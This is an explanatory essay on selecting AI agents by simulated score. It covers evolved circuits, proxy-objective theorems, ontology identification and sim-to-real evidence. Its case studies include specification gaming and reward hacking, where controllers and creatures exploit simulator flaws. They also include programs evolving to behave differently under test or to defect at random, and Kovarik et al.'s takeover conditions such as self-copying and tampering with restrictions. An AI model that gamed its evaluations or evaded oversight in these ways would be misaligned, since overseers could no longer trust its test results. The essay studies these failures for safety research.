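In experiments with electronic circuits, searches have readily found useful effects that no designer had modelled. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The search could use 100 logic cells in one corner of a chip that software can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The circuit had no clock, and the periods of the tones were around 100,000 times as long as the few nanoseconds a cell takes to respond.

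The search was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the better designs. It began with 50 random strings and loaded each onto the real chip, then played five half-second bursts of each tone and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

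Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. He could account for the circuit's behaviour with only 32 cells. Some of these had no path of connections to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he held them constant, in one case much worse. He suggested that they might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. A model of the chip as a network of logic gates includes neither effect. Later simulations with many different time delays and stray capacitances never reproduced the circuit's behaviour.

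*The evolved radio and its implications for modelling the evolution of novel sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempts to evolve an oscillator that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal from ten transistors, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Ten of his 20 runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target frequency. When he simulated circuits of this kind with all the stray capacitance he expected them to have, they did not oscillate.

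Some other circuits scored well without being stable oscillators. They had apparently picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and the signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only with an oscilloscope plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. A few oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

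These searches scored circuits in the real world, so real effects could raise a circuit's score even if nobody had thought of them. A simulator that lacked those effects would have scored the same circuits low. The experiments therefore show what a simulated search would miss. They don't directly show that a simulated search would select spurious effects, although the radio circuits do show a search exploiting a flaw in its scoring rule. That rule rewarded a strong signal even if the signal was just noise.

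Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a new sense, because the programmer has to decide in advance how the surroundings can affect each sensor. Unlimited computing power would weaken this argument, because engineers could then simulate the whole laboratory in detail. Radio waves obey well-known laws, so the engineers wouldn't have to guess that the computers mattered. They would still miss any effect whose laws nobody knew.

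The circuits also pose a problem for Soto's argument from compactness. Thompson's design was only 1,800 bits, but it depended on its particular patch of silicon. Its performance fell by about 7% when he moved it to another part of the same chip, and it made mistakes at temperatures outside the range in which it had evolved. Replacing the transistors in Layzell's oscillators with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Neither design had to store a description of the components it relied on, because the components were already there. A small design in Soto's box could likewise depend on some local detail of the simulated Earth without using any memory to describe it. The design's size would not count against it, though its results in his perturbed simulators should.

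### Spurious benefits and missing hazards

Suppose Soto's programmers write a rule that turns graphite into diamond above a certain pressure but leaves out temperature. A design that pressed cold graphite would save the energy that other designs use for heating, so it could make more simulated diamond and win. In reality, graphite needs heat as well as pressure, so the presses would make little or no diamond.

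A search responds in opposite ways to missing and spurious benefits. In an invented example, an ordinary design makes 80 units of diamond. A real effect that the simulator lacks would add 30 units, and a spurious effect appears to add 30. The equipment needed for either effect reduces output by 5 units.

| Effects the design uses | Simulated score | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 80 |
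| Only the real one | 75 | 105 |
| Only the spurious one | 105 | 75 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

The average error over the four designs is zero, but the search still picks the design with the worst real outcome, because that design spends resources on equipment that does nothing and omits equipment that would work. The damage is small here because the ordinary machinery keeps running. If the chosen design had abandoned ordinary production entirely, as the cold presses do, it would make almost no diamond.

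Leaving out a harmful effect can change the winner in the same way. A simulator based on the physics of 1890, before the discovery of radioactivity, would treat uranium as an ordinary heavy metal. A design that makes diamond from graphite might store uranium among its graphite blocks and come to no harm in the simulation. The first nuclear reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite, so in reality this arrangement could start a chain reaction.

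Keeping the two materials apart takes space and effort, which lowers the simulated score if the separation has no other use. An exhaustive search would therefore reject a precaution against fission if it reduced the amount of diamond by even one atom, although the simulator doesn't reward danger itself. The search would likewise reject precautions against any other hazard that the simulator leaves out. The condition S(d) ≤ R(d) no longer holds, because the simulator overrates every design that such a hazard would damage.

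### Quantities the simulator doesn't track

Some missing effects don't change the amount of diamond produced but matter to people. Suppose two coolants work equally well in the simulator, but one would destroy the ozone layer, which the simulator doesn't include. Designs that differ only in their coolant get the same score, so the search is as likely to pick one as the other. If the harmful coolant is slightly more efficient, the search always picks it.

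The same property can make something both efficient and harmful. Chlorofluorocarbons became popular coolants partly because they are chemically stable, but that stability also lets them last long enough to reach and damage the ozone layer. A search for stable coolants would tend to find harmful ones, even though it didn't reward the harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving things out of an objective is bound to make people worse off. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s₁ to s_L, all of which a person values. A robot optimises a proxy that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The model makes four main assumptions:

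- The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. The proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes.
- A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Once the limit is reached, having more of one thing means having less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot eventually raises the proxy as far as it can go, or without limit if it has no maximum.

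If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this final state need not be bad.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to any chosen level u or below, however low u is. It assumes that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that much utility is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The theorem also assumes that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, the guarantee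 doesn't hold for every proxy.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and quality begin at 1, diversity and well-being begin at 7, and nothing can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. If the proxy counts only revenue and quality, and the robot trades the attributes off evenly, utility first rises to 20, when all four equal 5. The robot keeps going until revenue and quality reach about 7.1 and the other two reach zero, which leaves utility at about 14.1, lower than at the start.

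The theorem applies most directly to things that the simulator includes but the outcome measure ignores. Trees contain carbon, for example, so a design can score higher by turning forests into diamond. But a simulator without ozone has no trade-off between ozone and diamond, so the search doesn't directly favour designs that damage the ozone layer. The selected design would damage it only by chance or as a by-product of something that raises the score. However, a wide enough search would select a design that uses so much matter and energy to make diamond that its by-products could affect almost everything people value.

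One of the remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy also values the remaining attributes as the person does, then any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. But if the simulator doesn't model the ozone layer, engineers can't check that a design leaves it unchanged.

They also suggest that a person could keep changing the proxy as the world changes. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the robot changes the world slowly and is "efficient", meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only to raise the proxy. This remedy fits selection by simulation poorly because the engineers choose a design once, and later corrections would depend on the selected agent accepting them. The search also doesn't require efficiency, since a design that destroys something for no benefit can tie for the highest score.

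In the diamond puzzle, the engineers want only diamond, so a correct measure covers everything they value. The theorem matters when the same method is used for people's actual goals.

### Hardware that never fails

The simulator can model the agent's own computer incorrectly. In Taylor's example of an agent whose goal refers only to an idealised computer, the agent's defences don't cover row hammer attacks. The agent would still guard against subagents corrupted by errors in its random-sampling methods, because those errors can also happen on the idealised computer. Row hammer faults would be worse than random ones because a daemon could cause them on purpose.

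Taylor's example concerns the agent's goal, but selection could produce the same blind spot in an agent that cares about the physical world. If simulated memory never fails, protecting it wastes resources. Computers that need reliable memory often store 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data. An agent that left the check bits out of the machines it built would have 12.5% more room for data, and would probably score higher. If one bit in a trillion flips each year in reality, a memory of 10²⁰ bits would accumulate 100 million errors a year, with nothing to correct them.

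This limits how far the earlier answer to the anvil problem applies. Selection favours agents that protect their hardware, but only from kinds of damage that occur in the simulator. Soto's simulator would include the physical layout of the supercomputer, so it would not have to treat the hardware as perfect. He would enter measured behaviour wherever the approximate laws depend on quantum effects, so the simulated memory would probably have the faults that somebody had already measured.

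Taylor notes that the agent might discover some of the faults itself, because most efficient ways of reasoning about logic have an empirical part that could detect wrong answers from the hardware. She also suggests that a general motive to have little impact might limit the harm an agent does to a physical world its goal doesn't mention. Neither would raise a candidate's score in a simulator with perfect hardware. The ability to detect wrong answers might still survive selection if it were useful for something else, but a motive to have little impact would lower the amount of diamond.

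### Disasters that a model can't contain

Before building the winner, the engineers could check its simulated future for signs of disaster, but finding none might not be reassuring. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) explains why with an example. Alice has built a rocket and expects it to land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model with a stationary Moon can't settle the argument. The rocket lands safely in that model because the model leaves out the Moon's motion, which is what worries Bob.

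Kovarik and colleagues apply this reasoning to the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true. They ask what a model would need in order to test one particular argument for it, and conclude that it must at least:

- build concepts such as harm out of more basic parts, so that the agent doesn't simply have one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm";
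- allow the agent to modify or dismantle almost anything;
- include outcomes that represent human extinction;
- give the agent some way round its restrictions, such as influencing other agents, copying itself, tampering with restrictions that are part of the same world, or using dynamics that its designer didn't know about.

Someone must also have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. Each of these conditions makes a model harder to analyse, so a model that meets them all may be too complex for rigorous proof. Experiments might require building dangerous AI. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods could fail to detect the danger, if it is real.

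Programmers can't deliberately write unknown physics into a simulator. Bugs will make it behave in ways they didn't expect, and Kovarik and colleagues accept that exploiting a bug can count, to a limited degree, as using unknown dynamics. But a bug that creates carbon doesn't help anyone predict what an undiscovered force would do.

But their list gives several ways round restrictions, and any one of them would be enough. A simulator that leaves out unknown physics could still show an agent persuading people to help it or copying itself to other machines. Suppose that half of all candidates would cause a disaster, and that 90% of those would do so by means the simulator includes. If the engineers recognise every disaster they see, a candidate that passes has about a 9% chance of being dangerous, down from 50%. If the simulator included none of the means of disaster, every dangerous candidate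 would pass, and passing would provide no evidence of safety. In practice, the share of disasters a simulation would reveal is hard to estimate, because it depends partly on physics that the engineers don't know.

The argument also doesn't show that any particular disaster will happen. Bob could say what Alice's model lacked, but someone who fears an entirely unknown effect can't, and they could raise the same objection to every model. Meeting the conditions doesn't make a model good enough either. A rocket model that included the Moon's motion would still be uninformative if it left out the Moon's diameter.

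Kovarik and colleagues leave open the possibility of dividing the problem into parts that simpler models can handle. Row hammer attacks could be one such part. Without building the agent, engineers can repeatedly read one row of a real memory chip, see which nearby bits change, and check whether their simulated chip does the same.

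## What the chosen agent would do on meeting unfamiliar physics

Once the engineers build the chosen agent, it will meet physics that its simulator lacked. It might learn the new laws or keep acting as if the simulator's laws held. If it learns the new laws, it will also need a way to decide what its goal means in a world that differs from the simulator.

### Why a fixed simulator doesn't reward questioning the laws

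Suppose that diamond is the hardest material in the simulator, but that undiscovered physics makes a harder one possible in reality. Compare three candidates, all of which observe their surroundings and adapt their plans:

- The fixed agent has the simulator's laws built in and never revises them. It wants diamond.
- The diamond-seeker works out the laws by experiment and wants diamond as the engineers mean it.
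- The hardness-seeker also works out the laws by experiment, but it wants as much as possible of the hardest material there is.

The figures below are invented.

| Candidate | Simulated score | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed agent | 100 | 60 |
| Diamond-seeker | 99 | 120 |
| Hardness-seeker | 99 | 0 |

In a single fixed simulator, the fixed agent scores slightly higher than one that experiments, because experiments take time and material, and any law they reveal could have been built into the design from the start. For every candidate that discovers a law by experiment, an exhaustive search also includes an otherwise identical candidate that has the law in memory and skips the experiment.

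The laws of physics would easily fit in a memory of 10²⁰ bits. If writing them down took ten billion bits, they would fill one ten-billionth of that memory. Soto's argument from compactness therefore gives no advantage to an agent that questions those laws.

The fixed agent's lead depends partly on how the engineers measure the outcome. If they count the diamond at one distant date, all three candidates might have used up the carbon within reach by then, and they would tie.

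The two learners tie in any case, because they run the same experiments, get the same results, and make diamond, the hardest material in the simulator. In reality, the hardness-seeker finds the harder material and makes that instead. Unlike a pretender, it doesn't need to deceive anyone or recognise the simulation. It pursues the same goal throughout, but the engineers couldn't see that this goal differed from theirs.

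### When learning pays

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) worked out when an agent should explore and when it should follow a built-in rule. Their agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. One always pays 0. The other's average payout is fixed during the agent's lifetime but varies between lifetimes, following a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ. Individual payouts from this second arm also vary at random, so the agent needs several pulls to judge it.

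Each pull of the uncertain arm loses one unit on average, and exploring helps only if the arm's average turns out to be positive. The chance of this is about 16% when σ is 1 and about 1 in 30,000 when σ is 0.25. Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp threshold between conditions where the agent should explore and those where it should never try the uncertain arm. Longer lifetimes favour exploration, but never exploring can be best even when the arm is worth knowing about, if its rewards are too noisy for the agent to learn enough in its lifetime.

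Neural networks trained on the task showed the same two kinds of behaviour. When Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks under conditions close to the threshold, some never pulled the uncertain arm, while others explored and learned.

A fixed simulator corresponds to a σ of zero, where exploring is worthless however long the agent lives. Soto's perturbed simulators wouldn't change this, because they all share the same laws. Engineers could also vary the laws. If the fixed agent scores 100 where its laws hold and 20 elsewhere, and the learners score 99 everywhere, the learners win once simulators with altered laws make up more than 1.25% of the weighted average. Severely limiting the agent's memory would have a similar effect if the memory could hold a method for discovering the laws but not the laws themselves. Either change could eliminate the fixed agent, but the learners would still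 tie with one another unless some copy of the simulator contained a material harder than diamond.

Mathematical results support the idea that varied worlds select for understanding. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, and that the model becomes exact for an optimal agent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) has a similar result and aims to recover the environment's true dynamics from the agent's behaviour. But a candidate run only in simulators has met only the simulators' laws, so a high score guarantees a good model of those laws and not of reality's. The theorems also concern what an agent knows rather than what it seeks, and the diamond-seeker and the hardness-seeker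 could know exactly the same things.

Learning one altered rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will cope with several. *OntoAct* (2026) tested several kinds of AI agent in seven worlds with altered rules about what an action requires. The paper's method had the best average score, but worlds that combined changes remained difficult. One rival method learned conditions so restrictive that they blocked its planning, and it waited repeatedly.

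### Testing an effect before relying on it

Soto claims that the search will discard any design that exploits unknown physics. This is true of designs that rely on an unknown effect from the start. A factory designed around such an effect would fail in the simulator and might score 40. But a design that first tries the effect on a small sample would see the trial fail in the simulator, having used some resources, and return to ordinary methods with a score of 99. In reality the trial would succeed, and the design could build the better factory.

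Such a design still loses to the fixed agent in a fixed simulator, because the search removes every trial that is bound to fail. If the laws vary, the search keeps the kinds of trial that succeed often enough to be worthwhile. The winner might then run broad experiments that happen to reveal an effect nobody had thought of, but it would have no reason to look for a kind of effect that never appeared in any copy. Soto is unsure whether a diamond maximiser whose physics stays fixed would count as a truly general intelligence.

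### A goal that refers to atoms

Discovering new physics may also leave a goal without a clear meaning. The diamond-seeker wants "diamond as the engineers mean it", but the engineers defined diamond in terms of the physics they knew. This is the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things a model represents as existing. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties. People may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, and even if they did, they might not know how to find it in the agent's model of the world. With hand-written physics, the outcome measure can be used to identify diamond in the simulator, but this doesn't show how the winning agent represents diamond in its own memory.

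In the usual example, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build a version of AIXI that considers only universes of classical atoms, and they tell it to maximise the number of carbon atoms bonded to four others. Experiments then show that atoms have parts. A sensible person would conclude that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons in the nucleus. This agent can't, because none of its hypotheses includes protons.

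According to *Ontology identification*, the simplest hypothesis left to the agent is a universe of classical atoms containing a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside the computer, and its behavior in ours would be hard to predict. A fixed agent that tried to explain its observations could end up in the same position. It would mistake the real world for a simulation, unlike a pretender, which correctly identifies the simulator as one.

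Letting the agent believe in nuclei wouldn't be enough. If its goal counts only diamond made of indivisible carbon atoms, every realistic future has zero value to it. It would act only on the tiny chance that indivisible atoms exist after all, exactly like an agent that believed only in indivisible atoms.

The missing step is redefining the terms of a goal to fit a new model, which *Ontology identification* calls utility rebinding. According to the essay, nobody has a formula for doing this sensibly. It is difficult partly because a redefinition can settle questions that never came up under the old goal. For example, carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. An agent that had not known about neutrons would have to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counted as diamond. People face a similar question when they ask whether a chimpanzee is a person,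 since chimpanzees have some but not all of the parts of a human mind.

The problem could arise well before an agent discovers any new physics. A practical agent would model an aeroplane in terms of wings rather than atoms when studying flight, and would think about atoms when studying chemistry. It might at any time find a more efficient way to represent diamond. Its goal would then have to carry over to the new representation, even though the laws of physics were the same.

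Designers could tell an agent to identify diamond as whatever causes pictures of diamonds, to look for things bonded to four similar things, or to ask its programmers when in doubt. Asking the programmers can run into the same problem, because an agent that thinks of them as collections of carbon atoms may be unable to find any in a world of quantum fields. None of these precautions raises a candidate's score in a simulator where the original definition never fails, so the search removes any precaution that lowers the score even slightly.

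### Translating a goal from one model to another

Peter de Blanc proposed a method for translating between an agent's old model and its new one in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. A matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model, and 1 marks the new one.

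The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. It can be uncertain, so that one new state corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another. If U is the agent's original utility function, the translated utility of a new state s is the average

U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U(t),

taken over the old states t. A second map, ψ, goes from old states to new ones.

Good maps let either model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent could translate its state into the old model, predict the effect there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc therefore chooses φ and ψ to minimise

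Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where the sums run over the actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices.

His test case is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four locations, then discovers it has five. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A computer search for good maps between the old and new models found several solutions that no small change could improve. The best of ten attempts matched the ends with the ends and split the middle location about equally between the two inner locations of the old model. Under this map, the right-hand end keeps a utility of 1 and everywhere else has 0, as common sense would suggest.

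The translation can lose detail. Suppose each of the four locations turned out to contain ten smaller ones, and φ matched each small location with the large one around it. All ten small locations at the right-hand end would then have a utility of 1, so the agent would have no reason to go all the way to the wall. A map that spread its probabilities more gradually could avoid this.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too demanding for large models. It covers only finite models and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. Someone also has to build the method into the agent. A candidate that had it would gain nothing from it in a single fixed simulator, because its initial model would never need replacing.

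### Whether natural concepts carry over

Rebinding might happen without a special method if any capable learner would form the concept of diamond. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that there are natural ways to summarise the world, and that many kinds of mind come to use roughly the same ones, including those behind ordinary human concepts. If so, an agent that formed the concept of diamond in a simulator might still recognise diamond after discovering that atoms have parts.

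Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which a concept is guaranteed to carry over. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two separate portions of a gas, but explain them with different concepts. Alice's concept is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Alice knows its value, one part tells her nothing more about the other.
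- Redundancy: she can work out its value from either part alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. Alice would measure almost the same temperature in either of two portions of the gas, and once she knows it, she can learn almost nothing more about the molecules' motions in one portion by studying those in the other.

Suppose Bob's concept satisfies mediation, meaning that it accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Bob can then work out Alice's concept from his, because each part alone reveals hers. Conversely, if Alice's concept can be recovered from every concept that satisfies mediation, each part alone must determine it, because a complete description of either part satisfies mediation. If mediation holds exactly but redundancy holds only to within ε bits of uncertainty, Bob's concept leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

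This is encouraging for de Blanc's example of a goal defined by temperature, because a new theory of atoms can leave the concept of temperature intact. The concept of diamond might survive similarly, because either half of a large crystal is enough to identify the material.

The guarantee requires the old and new models to agree about the two parts, though they may disagree about everything else. If the unfamiliar physics changes how carbon crystals behave, the models may disagree about the things the goal refers to. Natural latents also don't exist for every set of observations.

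Wentworth and Lorell point to several signs that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what a word might refer to. Neural networks contain structures that people can interpret, and researchers have successfully merged parts of different networks. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 review, reports that Wentworth gave a probability of about 70% to one version of the idea, which concerns systems trained for predictive power.

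Others dispute how much this evidence shows. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes how researchers there re-examined claims that AI models' representations grow more similar as the models become more capable. They questioned what the similarity scores meant and found a more complicated picture. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current systems are converging on the statistics of the human-scale world, as seen through human instruments and theories, rather than on reality's own categories. This objection is especially relevant to an agent selected in a simulator, because its concepts would have proved useful only in a world that people wrote.

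Even if diamond is a natural concept, so is hardness, and an agent that learned either concept could carry it into the real world perfectly. Naturalness could still affect which agent is selected if the search breaks ties at random, because a goal that takes ten fewer bits to write appears in about a thousand times as many memory settings. Diamond would have an advantage if it were simpler to describe than the alternatives. But an agent that copied the simulator's way of storing atoms could define its goal very briefly, as type-6 objects with four type-6 neighbours, and that goal might have no clear meaning once atoms turned out to have parts.

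## Whether a high simulated score predicts a good real outcome

Nobody can run an exhaustive search over agent designs, but engineers often select or train agents in a simulator and then test them outside it. Some tests use physical robots. Others use a video game, with a neural network trained to imitate that game as the simulator. In those experiments the original game stands in for the real world, so the agent's score in it is the real outcome.

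### Evolved designs that exploited simulated physics

The oldest evidence comes from digital evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies, mutates and selects designs according to a score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of unexpected results, one of which is close to the diamond problem. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The score came from the physicists' carefully checked model of the forces between carbon atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space, because the model gave that arrangement a very low energy. After the physicists patched the model to forbid this, the next search found other very low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical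 law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Karl Sims bred virtual creatures to swim in a simulator that advanced time in small steps. It calculated each step with a simple approximation that worked for ordinary movement but accumulated errors when body parts moved fast. The creatures evolved a rapid twitch that turned these errors into free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

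A later simulator for soft robots took longer time steps when a robot had fewer cells, and evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During one long step, a robot's lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with an upward force, which made the robot vibrate its way across the ground. The design of each robot therefore determined how accurately the simulator modelled it. Similarly, a candidate in Soto's scheme could avoid the atomic model, which applies only where carbon is concentrated, by spreading its carbon out.

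Programs with nothing resembling thought have also evolved to behave differently under test. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs as random as the ordinary ones. The programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so a program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. This is the strategy of defecting at random described earlier. Ofria finally stopped the programs from speeding up by tracking copying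 rates along each line of descent and removing any program that was about to outpace its ancestors.

Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often simulated evolution ends in an exploit. It may also leave out subtler exploits, since researchers noticed these because the results looked absurd.

*AI Finds A Way*, a sequel by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), adds 26 cases, many from neural networks trained by trial and error. In one, Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The first playing field had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the field and penalised agents for leaving it. The seekers then learned to ride on a box over the hiders' defences, because the simulator let agents push themselves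 along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall by hitting a corner at just the right angle.

In the same training, the agents learned to barricade doorways and use ramps to climb over walls, which would make sense in a real game of hide-and-seek. They developed these ordinary skills alongside the exploits, which fits the earlier suggestion that a general agent in a flawed simulator would use the flaw as well as its other skills.

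### An agent trained inside a learned game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) compared an agent's scores inside and outside its simulator. They used a version of the game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a video game and trained a neural network to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for the controller that survived longest in the network's predictions. The controller was small, with 1,088 adjustable numbers. They trained controllers at five settings of the temperature, which determined how random the predictions were, and tested them over 100 episodes of the actual game.

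| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were almost perfect in the model and slightly worse than random play in the game. At 0.10, scoring well in the model took no skill because the hazard was missing. The model had learned that monsters might or might not shoot, but with so little randomness it never generated a future in which they did, so there was nothing to dodge. In early experiments, the controller also actively exploited the model by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting or put out fireballs as they formed.

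Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why such exploits are easy to find. The controller could read the hidden variables the model used to generate the game, as if a player could see the game engine's memory. It could also steer into situations unlike any in the recorded play, where the model's predictions were wrong.

More randomness made the exploits unreliable, and training across varied physics uses the same principle. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller beat the leading public score of 820. But someone who saw only the simulated scores in the middle column would have preferred the controllers that failed in the actual game. Across the five temperatures, the correlation between simulated and actual scores is about −0.9. The comparison is slightly unfair to selection by simulation, because each temperature is in effect a different simulator, and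 an outer optimiser would compare candidates in the same one. Still, Ha and Schmidhuber knew that 1.15 was the best setting only because they had tried the controllers in the actual game.

### Robots that slid along simulated walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether the better of two robot programs in simulation would also be better in a real room. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory in three ways, scanned each arrangement in 3D, and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator already used in a navigation competition. Nine programs then made the same journeys in the laboratory and in the simulator, 810 in total. The 405 journeys with the physical robot took 40.5 hours.

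If program i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages, then the correlation is

Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²].

A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

With settings much like those of the competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the programs reached the goal almost every time in the Habitat simulator, but their real success rates varied widely. One cause was that a simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, and the programs had learned to push into obstacles and slide round them. The real robot stopped when its bumper touched something. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line went through the wall, so some routes were recorded as shorter than the shortest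 possible one.

Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements. Its predictions were best with no sliding and no noise.

| Measure | Competition settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for success weighted by path length | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of programs in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

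The improvement is large, but the same nine programs were used both to choose the settings and to measure the result, so a tenth program might fit less well. Nobody trained any programs in the corrected simulator to see whether they would learn to exploit another flaw.

The correlation also doesn't show whether the search would pick a good program. The simulator was poor under the competition settings, but the program with the highest path-weighted score in it, 0.81, was also the best on the robot, where it scored 0.74. Two others scored 0.80 in the simulator but only 0.61 and 0.58 on the robot, so the best program led in the simulator by only 0.01.

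Small differences between the simulated and real room mattered too. When Kadian and colleagues deleted 5% of the triangles in the scanned surfaces, the correlation fell by 23%. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a similar dependence when it compared vision systems on four robot tasks. Scores on a general simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real performance, compared with 0.895 for scores in simulations built to match the real equipment closely.

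### Agents that succeeded outside their simulators

Learned simulators have improved a great deal since 2018. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without playing it. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get one. A neural network learned to predict the game from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent first imitated the human players, then improved by practising in the network's simulation of the game.

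Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes of Minecraft itself, each in a new random world. It obtained a diamond in 0.7% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and made a stone pickaxe in over 90%. An agent that was built on a large vision-language model and only imitated the recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 also did better after practising in its learned model than it had after imitation alone, especially on the harder items.

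The simulator's memory covered only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes became unclear or changed. Hafner and colleagues call it "far from a full clone of the game". In this respect the result supports Soto, because skills learned in a rough simulation worked in the original game.

But the training tightly restricted the search. It penalised the agent for departing from the imitation policy, to keep its behaviour reasonable, and started each practice session from a recorded situation. The learning rule depended only on whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much, so a huge spurious reward had no more effect than a small genuine one. An outer optimiser that takes the highest score has none of these restrictions.

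In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), an agent trained in a learned model of a ten-hero team battle game won 70.2% of its real games on one of the two sides. At one stage, however, every attempt to train it further in the model brought its real win rate close to zero within a few updates, whatever the learning rate, while measurements in the model showed steady progress. The agent was learning to stop fighting, and no measurement taken inside the model revealed this.

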